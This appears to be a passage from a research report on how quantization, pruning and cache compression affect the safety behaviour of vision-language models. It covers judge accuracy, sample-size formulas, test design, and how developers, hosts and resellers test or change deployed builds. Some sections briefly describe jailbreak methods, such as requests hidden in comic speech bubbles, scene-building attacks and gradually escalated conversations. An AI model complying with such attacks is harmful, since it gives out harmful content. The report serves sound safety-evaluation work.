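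### Eight-bit answers and the batch

Servers process several prompts together in a batch, and with one 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), the answers depended on which prompts shared the batch. LLM.int8() rounds activations as well as weights. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of its multiple-choice answers, compared with at most 0.6% for the 16-bit models. In two of six models, rearranging the batches changed more answers than quantization did. Padding the prompts to equal length was enough to change 2.2% to 5.6% of answers. The 4-bit method, which rounds only the weights, did not have this problem.

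Free-form replies varied more. When SmolLM2-1.7B answered the 520 harmful requests twice at 8 bits, in different batch orders, only 4% of the replies were identical. The refusal label changed on 35 prompts, 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. Even so, the overall refusal rate was about 9 to 10 points above the 16-bit rate in both orders.

All of these models are much smaller than the ones most people use, and Abbas and colleagues can't say whether the errors shrink with size.

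### When a defense writes the keywords

Searching responses for refusal phrases can badly miscount refusals. In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, a study of eight vision-language models, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) re-examined their own earlier tests of safety prompts on InternVL and Qwen-VL models. One prompt told the model to reason step by step about whether the request was safe, including whether it asked for harmful, illegal or unethical content. Their list of refusal phrases included the single words "harmful", "unsafe" and "unethical", so a model that wrote "not harmful, illegal, or unethical" and then answered the question counted as refusing.

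Of 28,000 replies to harmless questions about images, the phrase search flagged 7,532 as refusals, while a language-model judge found about 138, or 0.52%, a 55-fold difference. Among the flagged replies that had in fact answered the question, 90% came from configurations with the step-by-step prompt. The judge saw shortened answers without the questions, and when it labeled replies twice, the two sets of labels seldom agreed on which were refusals. But it would have had to miss nearly all of the real refusals for its errors to explain the difference.

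The same error makes defenses look better on harmful requests. Adding two safety prompts raised the keyword-based safety score in 27 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The stored data can't show how much of that increase was real.

Two of the faults that Nutfullin and colleagues found would distort any comparison of builds, though they didn't test compression. One benchmark had images for only 360 of its 2,000 entries, and the software silently sent the text alone for the others. In the tests on harmless questions, three models returned empty replies because the prompts lacked the chat format, and the scoring rule for harmful requests counted an empty reply as safe.

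### Judges of image-based requests

Language-model judges avoid the simplest keyword errors, but they disagree widely on replies to image-based requests. For *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 prompts whose danger is clear only from the text and image together, such as "Should I drink all of this?" with a picture of bleach. People labeled 4,000 replies from ten vision-language models and found about 4.5% unsafe. The researchers then tested how well eight automated judges could reproduce those labels.

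The table shows four of the judges. Precision is the share of flagged replies that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe replies that the judge flagged. The last column gives the unsafe rate each judge would report, which follows from the other two.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 91% | about 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53% | 68% | about 6% |
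| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 52% | about 4.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 54% | 20% | about 2% |

About half of the replies Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged as unsafe were safe, but its estimate of the unsafe rate would still have been right because its false alarms and misses canceled out. They might not cancel out on a compressed build. These judges are from 2024, and newer ones may be more accurate.

The human labels also showed that many replies were "safe by accident": the model gave no unsafe advice but didn't recognize the danger. One model, told "I am going to eat this" with a picture of dishwasher tablets, replied that it had no information about what the user would eat. Such replies made up 53% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers. A compressed build that gave more such replies would look safer in a test that reports only "safe" and "unsafe".

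Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested judges against human labels on actual jailbreaks. They put each request in the last speech bubble of a three-panel comic and asked the model to complete the story. People labeled 2,869 replies, with a kappa of 0.75. On harmful requests, a majority vote of three judges missed 18% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If the judges had these same error rates on two builds, they would measure a real 10-point rise in attack success as about 7 points.

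The judges did much worse on harmless requests about sensitive topics. They flagged 352 of 1,435 replies as harmful, while people flagged 45. For example, the judges wrongly flagged replies that merely mentioned adult content.

Smaller checks look more reassuring, but they point to a consistent bias. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with a human majority on 92% of 50 replies to attacks that build the harmful request into a scene. It put attack success at 72%, and the people put it at 80%. A similar check in *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) found 94% agreement, with rates of 72% and 78%. These figures imply four disagreements in the first check and three in the second, and in all seven the judge missed a successful attack. With a panel of five language models that discuss each reply, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SafeBench*, reached a kappa of 0.89 against human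 labels. (This SafeBench is unrelated to the FigStep data that Gu and colleagues call by the same name.)

Text-only judges vary at least as much. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier identified 97% of the harmful replies, while three general chat models identified between 6% and 65%.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that some differences between judges come from definitions rather than mistakes. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores full and partial compliance separately. When an attacker gradually escalated a typed conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13% of attempts obtained full compliance and 49% obtained full or partial compliance. A build that gives vaguer harmful answers than another could therefore score better on full compliance but the same on the combined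 measure.

These checks of multimodal judges show that the judges make enough mistakes to matter. None of the checks measured errors separately for compressed and original builds, so they don't show whether compression changes the error rate.

### How many prompts a test needs

Even if a judge labels every response correctly, a comparison with too few prompts can't detect a small change in safety. When two builds answer the same prompts, only the prompts whose labels differ between builds show which is safer. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, checks whether label changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain.

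Let d be the changed-label rate and δ the paired shift. The number of prompts needed to detect the shift 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

n = (1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − δ²))² / δ²

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula for this kind of test to Connor (1987). If 10% of prompts change label, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 310 prompts, of which about 31 would change label, roughly 23 toward harm and 8 away from it. Detecting a 2-point shift takes about 1,960 prompts. If 20% change label, close to the highest rate in Kaya's 4-bit builds, the required number of prompts doubles to about 630 for a 5-point shift and 3,920 for a 2-point shift.

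The table applies the formula to common multimodal benchmarks. The sizes come mainly from Ying and colleagues. The figure for MSSBench comes from *SafeRI* (2026). MSSBench tests whether a model notices that a scene makes a request dangerous.

| Benchmark | Harmful prompts | Smallest shift detectable 80% of the time, if 10% of labels change |
|---|---|---|
| MSTS | 400 | 4.4 points |
| FigStep | 500 | 4.0 points |
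| MSSBench, unsafe half | 980 | 2.8 points |
| MM-SafetyBench | 1,680 | 2.2 points |
| JailBreakV, base requests | 2,000 | 2.0 points |
| SafeBench | 2,300 | 1.8 points |

Most of the benchmarks in the table could detect the 6-to-13-point increases that Wang, Lyu and colleagues measured after visual token pruning. A 2-point shift, a loss that developers often tolerate in accuracy, is near or below the smallest change that each benchmark can reliably detect. A smaller shift could still show up by chance, but a test would usually miss it.

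The real limits are somewhat worse. MSTS uses each of its 200 images with two wordings, so its 400 prompts aren't fully independent. Judge errors also shrink the measured shift. With the error rates that Tan, Hu and Lee found on harmful requests, a true 5-point shift would be measured as 3.6 points, and detecting it would take about 600 prompts instead of 310.

Using different prompts for each build would make differences even harder to detect. For 40 pairs of text-only models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found that the unpaired formula typically required about twice as many questions as the paired formula. Collecting several answers to each question also helps if the models sample their words at random. In one example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten answers per question instead of one lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5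 points.

### Designing a test for differential degradation

A developer who wants to compare a compressed vision-language model with its original should give both the same prompts, under the settings users will get. Those settings include the quantization method and calibration data, the pruning rate and layer, the cache format, the chat format and the serving software. The developer should also save the images and text that reached the model, and count empty replies and errors separately from refusals. MUSE stores most of this automatically for each attack, including the media delivered at every turn.

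The test also needs a null build, such as Kaya's 8-bit versions, to show how much scores shift when compression has barely changed the model. An 8-bit build may not qualify, since SmolLM2-1.7B refused about 10 points more often with LLM.int8(). Rerunning the original model with its batches rearranged is more reliable. For pruning, the developer could also delete a few visual tokens at random.

Human reviewers should check the judge's labels on replies from both builds without knowing which build produced each reply. The pairs whose label changed are the most informative, and a 500-prompt benchmark with a 10% changed-label rate has only 50 of them. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the pairs whose label stayed the same, because the judge may have missed the same harmful answer in both builds or a change between them.

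The test also needs harmless prompts, to measure over-refusal. The safe half of MSSBench has 980 of them, and *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) uses 428 harmless image-text pairs that look unsafe, from the MMSafeAware dataset. In the comic experiment, two defenses lowered attack success in most models, but in several they also added more than 80 percentage points to the share of harmless goals refused at least once.

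Results by category can reveal a loss that doesn't show in the average, for example if refusals hold up for typed requests but fail for text in images. But small categories can't support firm conclusions. FigStep has 50 prompts per topic, so if 10% of the labels in a topic change between builds, that is only five changes. Even if all five change from safe to harmful, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.06. Testing ten categories at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so the developer should choose the important categories in advance or correct for the number of tests.

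Finally, the developer has to compare the safety loss with the capability loss, using confidence intervals for both and limits set beforehand. "No significant change" isn't enough. With 400 prompts and a 10% changed-label rate, a measured shift of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 points either way, which rules out a 5-point loss of safety but not a 2-point loss.

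## Observation of practice: which version of a model is tested?

Comparing a compressed model with its original is useful only if the compressed version tested is the one people use. That version includes the weights, the serving settings and any filters around the model. One company may choose all of these, or a developer may publish the weights, a volunteer may round them, and a hosting company may serve them with an 8-bit cache.

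If a developer publishes no safety result for a compressed version, outsiders usually can't tell whether it didn't run the test or kept the result private. A few documents make this clear. OpenAI states that all its evaluations of one open-weight release used the 4-bit format that people download, and the maker of a 4-bit Gemma build states that nobody has benchmarked it.

### Developers that serve their own models

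Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model, which accepts images and text. They share the same weights, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and only vetted users get direct access to it. Unless the card notes otherwise, Anthropic tested the "final snapshots", meaning the weights at the end of training.

Anthropic tested the final snapshot, which rules out the possibility that it tested an early snapshot and released a later one. But the same snapshot can run at 16, 8 or 4 bits, with or without a rounded cache, so the evaluation servers could still have used different settings from the servers that handle customer requests.

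OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers refusals, over-refusal, jailbreaks and disallowed requests that combine text with images. On the image tests, Astra generally did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, apart from a drop in the hate category that was not statistically significant. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks and jailbreak tests without the safeguards, such as classifiers, that surround the model in production, to measure the model's own behavior. In that respect, users get more protection than the tested version had. In its descriptions of these tests, OpenAI doesn't specify the number format or cache format, or say whether the images were compressed.

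This gap in reporting isn't evidence of a gap in testing. If evaluators send their prompts to the same servers customers use, the results already reflect any compression on those servers. Anthropic's tests on claude.ai, its consumer product, probably come closest to this. In those tests, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

Both the model and its settings can change after launch. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 card that it is "continually iterating" on its models, so scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from the published ones. OpenAI also reported safety evaluations for the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, and its *Deployment safety* page lists several additions to its GPT-6 cards from October. A new snapshot can therefore lead to new safety tests, but it is not clear from these documents whether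 a new cache format for the same snapshot would.

Developers sometimes apply safety results from one setting of a model to another. According to 4o4-ai, a website that reviewed the GPT-5.5 system card, GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model with extra parallel computation, and OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. This isn't a case of compression, since Pro adds computation. Extending a model's safety results to a low-precision version in the same way would be risky, because even two 4-bit builds of one model can differ in how often they refuse.

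Even a developer with full control can test a model under the wrong settings. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026. On September 22, it revised the scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the original evaluations.

### Faults that appear after release

In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems lowered the quality of some of Claude's replies. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, collected the details that Anthropic had published:

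| Models | Duration | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 56.5 hours | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | "A small percentage" |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | August 26 to September 5 | "Some" |

Anthropic added in its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), that one fault had also affected Opus 3. The company declared the incident resolved on September 17.

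These accounts concern the quality of replies and don't establish any effect on refusals. They are still relevant to safety testing because the faults arose in models that people were already using, so tests before release couldn't have detected them.

A later safety test could easily have missed such a fault too. If the fault affects 1% of requests, it will appear about five times in a 500-prompt test. Even if all five replies changed from refusal to compliance, the refusal rate would fall by one point, which a test of that size can't reliably detect. Monitoring live traffic works better for rare faults because it covers many more requests. OpenAI says it continues to monitor its safety categories after launch and adjusts its safeguards accordingly.

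### Official low-bit releases

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, both text-only, are the clearest example of a developer testing the compressed version it released. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company rounded most of the weights (98% of the larger model's parameters) to the 4-bit MXFP4 format as part of post-training, the stage in which it also taught the models to refuse. All evaluations used this format, according to the documentation in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* repository.

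The tests covered disallowed requests, jailbreaks, conflicts between the operator's and the user's instructions, and hallucination. Both gpt-oss models resisted jailbreaks about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini but hallucinated more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers was 91% for gpt-oss-20b, 78% for gpt-oss-120b and 75% for o4-mini.

OpenAI attributes this difference to size, because smaller models know less about the world. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include a 16-bit version of gpt-oss, so it can't show whether rounding contributed. Testing the released build does show how it behaves, which matters more to someone deciding whether to use gpt-oss than how compression changed it.

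Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking is also a 4-bit model by design. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* page calls the resulting savings in time and memory "lossless", but it doesn't name the measure used, so readers can infer little about safety from the claim.

Google offers an official 4-bit build of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, its vision-language model. Google made it with quantization-aware training (QAT), which simulates rounding during extra training so that the weights can adapt to it. Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models* reports that the model trained for about 5,000 steps to match the output probabilities of the unrounded version, and that this reduced the increase in perplexity from 4-bit rounding by 54%.

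This is a form of distillation, with the unrounded model as the teacher. The effect on refusals therefore depends partly on whether the training data include harmful requests. Perplexity is a poor measure of this effect, since it barely changed in one of the cases where Kaya measured a change in jailbreak compliance in a text-only model.

Google's model card for the 4-bit build, *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, gives no separate safety result for that build. The card's benchmark scores are for the pre-trained Gemma 3 models, before instruction tuning, so they measure neither the 4-bit build nor the instruction-tuned model it was made from. The safety tests used text and image prompts, all in English, and covered child safety, content safety and representational harms. The card reports "minimal policy violations" across all model sizes.

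The card reports that Google tested the Gemma 3 family for safety but gives no separate figures for the 4-bit build. Google may have run the same tests on that build before releasing it. A developer who applies the family's results to the 4-bit build is assuming that rounding and retraining did not change the model's refusals.

What a safety test covers also depends on the software that runs the model. According to Google's instructions, the 4-bit file accepts images in llama.cpp, but not in the program Ollama when Ollama loads it through Hugging Face, the site that hosts the file. A safety test run in Ollama this way would not measure how the model responds to harmful requests written inside pictures.

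In June 2026, Google released low-bit versions of Gemma 4, including a new format for phones. According to Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* announcement, the format stores some parts of the model at 2 bits and keeps its "core reasoning layers" at higher precision. It also compresses the key-value cache and sets the scales for rounding activations in advance. The small E2B model takes 1 GB of memory in this format. Google writes that the releases preserve the model's capabilities and quality and do better than models rounded in the ordinary way after training. The announcement gives no results for refusal, jailbreaks or hallucination.

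The phone format therefore combines several approximations that researchers have mostly tested separately. Their effects on safety could add up or partly cancel out. Only a test of the finished build would show which, and Google is well placed to run one because it has both the build and the original model.

Meta also compresses models for phones. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), it quantized its text-only Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters in two ways: quantization-aware training and SpinQuant, which applies learned rotations to suppress outliers before rounding. Each model therefore has two official low-bit builds, and a safety result for one build doesn't automatically apply to the other.

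*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model with about 3 billion parameters that Apple optimized for its own chips. App developers can use the model through a software framework on the device. If they run their safety tests through that framework, they test the version that users have, with whatever compression Apple applied. They would need to repeat the tests when Apple updates the model.

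### Builds by third parties

Anyone can round open weights with little equipment. FriendliAI hosts the model card for a 4-bit build of Gemma 4 12B made on a laptop with a 16 GB graphics chip. The software rounded the weights directly in the files, without loading the model or using calibration data. The build's maker kept the image and audio encoders at 16 bits because vLLM could not have loaded the result otherwise.

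The model card lists "None" under "Evaluation". The maker expects this version to lose more quality than Google's QAT build and asks readers to treat published Gemma 4 scores as describing the 16-bit model. Because the card discloses the lack of testing, developers don't have to infer it from missing results. This disclosure is more useful to them than a table of scores copied from another version.

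Google's own 4-bit build of the same model differs in ways that its name doesn't show. Each scale covers 32 weights, compared with 128 in the third-party build, so outliers do less damage. Someone looking for a 4-bit Gemma 4 12B could download either build, but the smaller file (7.74 GB, compared with 10.26 GB) has not been tested.

Other makers refer readers to the original model's documentation. leok7v, in *gemma-4-12b-it-qat*, writes that the base model's biases and limitations carry over to the repackaged build. That is a reasonable warning about weaknesses, but strengths such as refusing harmful requests can't be assumed to carry over too.

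Some builds also come with serving instructions that add approximations. VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* is named for its 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, but the suggested command also stores the cache in e4m3, so a user who copies it gets all three approximations. E4m3 is the milder of the two FP8 formats that lowered refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Hosts that choose the settings

Companies that host open models save money by compressing them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that the cost of large models and the pressure to respond quickly give hosts an incentive to use smaller or quantized versions. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also lists context windows, safety wrappers and interface implementation as differences between hosts. A safety wrapper, such as a filter, could hide that the underlying model refuses less often,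 or make a host look safer than the original.

Some hosts disclose their settings. Google published an unrounded version of Gemma 3 12B that it had trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Featherless' *google/gemma-3-12b-it-qat-int4-unquantized* (2025) page lists this version in FP8, with a context window of 32,000 tokens, though the model supports 128,000. Customers therefore get a format that differs from both Google's 16-bit weights and its 4-bit build, but they know which format to test.

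A host's page can also make a developer's scores look like the host's own. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview* repeats OpenAI's introduction to its safety tests almost word for word, gives a table of scores, and then lists vLLM and H200 graphics processors as the serving setup. A reader could easily think the scores came from testing that setup. Here the weights use the same 4-bit format that OpenAI tested, so any difference in scores would have to come from the software or other settings.

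When a host discloses nothing, customers can compare its replies with those of a reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this that needs only the text of the replies. The customer collects several replies to the same prompts from both sources. The test then counts how many positions in a pair of replies contain the same token and computes

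D = (average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the host) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

Suppose two replies from the reference match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the host. A reply from the reference and one from the host match at only 9 on average. Then D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the host served the same model with the same settings, all three averages would be about 12 and D would be close to zero. To decide whether 6 is too large to be due to chance, the customer compares it with the values D takes when both sets of replies come from the reference.

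In simulations with an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change, such as quantization or watermarking, about three quarters of the time. Gao and her coauthors then applied it to hosts of four text-only Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged 11 of 31 endpoints (a host's access point for one model) as different from the weights Meta had released. At the 5% significance level used in the simulations, chance alone would produce one or two false alarms. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than a different language model would have.

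These results are good evidence that many hosts changed something, but they don't identify the cause, which could be quantization, a watermark or an error in the sampling settings. They also don't measure safety, since the prompts only asked the model to continue passages from Wikipedia. A host could fail this test without changing how often the model refuses requests, or pass it even though its version of the model refuses fewer harmful ones.

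The same method could test refusals directly if the customer recorded whether each reply was a refusal instead of counting matching tokens. For a single prompt, D would equal the squared difference between the two refusal rates. If the reference refused a request 90% of the time and the host 70%, D would be 0.2² = 0.04. Gao and her coauthors preferred to compare the text because this version would miss most other changes, but ignoring those changes would be an advantage for a customer worried about safety.

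More recent audits examine hosts whose behavior varies from request to request. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) treats each route to a hosted model as a separate object and distinguishes persistent differences from intermittent ones. This distinction matters for any safety test that runs only once, because its requests may all reach a server with unusual settings, or all miss it. The audit compared hosted DeepSeek endpoints with a trusted reference and related the differences to scores on science questions and command-line tasks, which measure ability rather than safety.

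### Moonshot's checks on its hosts

Moonshot AI has gone further than most developers in checking how other companies run its models. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which it published in April 2026 with its Kimi K2.6 model, describes users' reports of strange benchmark scores, many of which resulted from wrong sampling settings. After testing a range of hosts, the company concluded that differences between third-party services and its own were widespread.

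Moonshot AI responded with a set of public checks called the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes an earlier version that focused on tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate software. The newer version also tests images and long answers.

| Check | Purpose | Score on Moonshot's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling parameters | Confirms that the host enforces the required settings | Pass required |
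| OCRBench | Tests image handling in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Tests how the host prepares varied images | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Reveals cache faults and quantization damage in long answers | 98.4 |
| Tool calls | Tests when and how the model calls tools | Separate reference results |
| SWE-Bench | Tests full programming tasks | No score listed |

None of these checks measures refusals, jailbreak resistance or over-refusal. They measure quality, and they are well chosen for that. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on text-only models, for example, AIME revealed damage from cache eviction that mostly did not show up on an easier mathematics test.

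A host could change a model's safety behavior and still pass the image checks. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on Qwen-2.5-VL, light pruning barely changed the OCRBench score but noticeably increased how often the model refused harmful text in images. The OCRBench score can't show whether refusals rose or fell. Researchers have also found inputs that cause failures only when token compression is on, so tests of the uncompressed model miss these failures. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* concludes that robustness assessments that ignore compression can be "overly optimistic".

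Adding a safety test to the Vendor Verifier would require little extra computation. The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, and AIME requires 32 attempts at every problem, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. A few hundred harmful requests and an equal number of harmless ones would need far less computation because most of the answers are short. Moonshot AI already gives hosts early access to new models so that they can check their systems before release, and the safety test could be run then.

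### Resellers and substituted models

Some endpoints may not run the model they advertise. *KBF* (2026) reports an audit of eleven platforms that resell access to other companies' models. The audit flagged 12 of 42 endpoints as inconsistent with the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the audit. This suggests that some resellers replace expensive models with cheaper ones.

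The clearest safety differences between endpoints come from a similar audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compared three popular resale services with the official ones. The resellers' harmfulness scores ranged from about 0.23 points below the official model's score to nearly double it. Gemini 2.5 Flash also answered fewer medical exam questions correctly through the resellers, about 37% compared with about 84% through Google's service.

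Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that identifies models by the patterns in their replies. At least some of the differences are therefore more likely to come from substitution of another model than from compression, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a difference in behavior doesn't reveal its cause. The audit shows how far an endpoint's safety can differ from that of the model named in its label, but not how much quantization or cache compression contributes.

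Zhang and colleagues found such services in the code of 187 academic papers. If researchers measured jailbreaks through one of these services, they may have reported a safety score for a model they never tested.

### When the law requires new tests

Legal duties to retest mostly depend on who changes a model and how much, not on the compression method. According to Anthropic's system card, the company's compliance framework covers the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The EU code's safety chapter, which covers severe, large-scale risks from the most capable models, commits developers to update their safety report if they have reason to believe its conclusions no longer hold. The California law requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Under both, the developer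 is the first to judge whether a new number format matters. A moderate drop in ordinary refusals would probably not trigger either requirement.

Third parties that compress open models have even fewer duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Rounding weights on a laptop uses a negligible fraction of that. Because the threshold depends only on computation, someone who compresses a model this way generally doesn't become its provider, even if the compressed version has lost most of its refusals.

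Rules for particular products focus more on the effect of a change. In the United States, the manufacturer of a cleared medical device must submit a new notification to the Food and Drug Administration before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. United Nations Regulation No. 156, which many countries apply to vehicle software, requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects systems that regulators have approved. Both rules could apply to model compression, though neither mentions it.

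A manufacturer that quantizes the vision-language model in an approved product would therefore have to judge whether the change could affect how the product works. For a medical device that describes X-rays, this would probably mean testing for missed findings, invented findings and overconfidence. The manufacturer would be less likely to test for jailbreaks, unless it had identified misuse as a risk.
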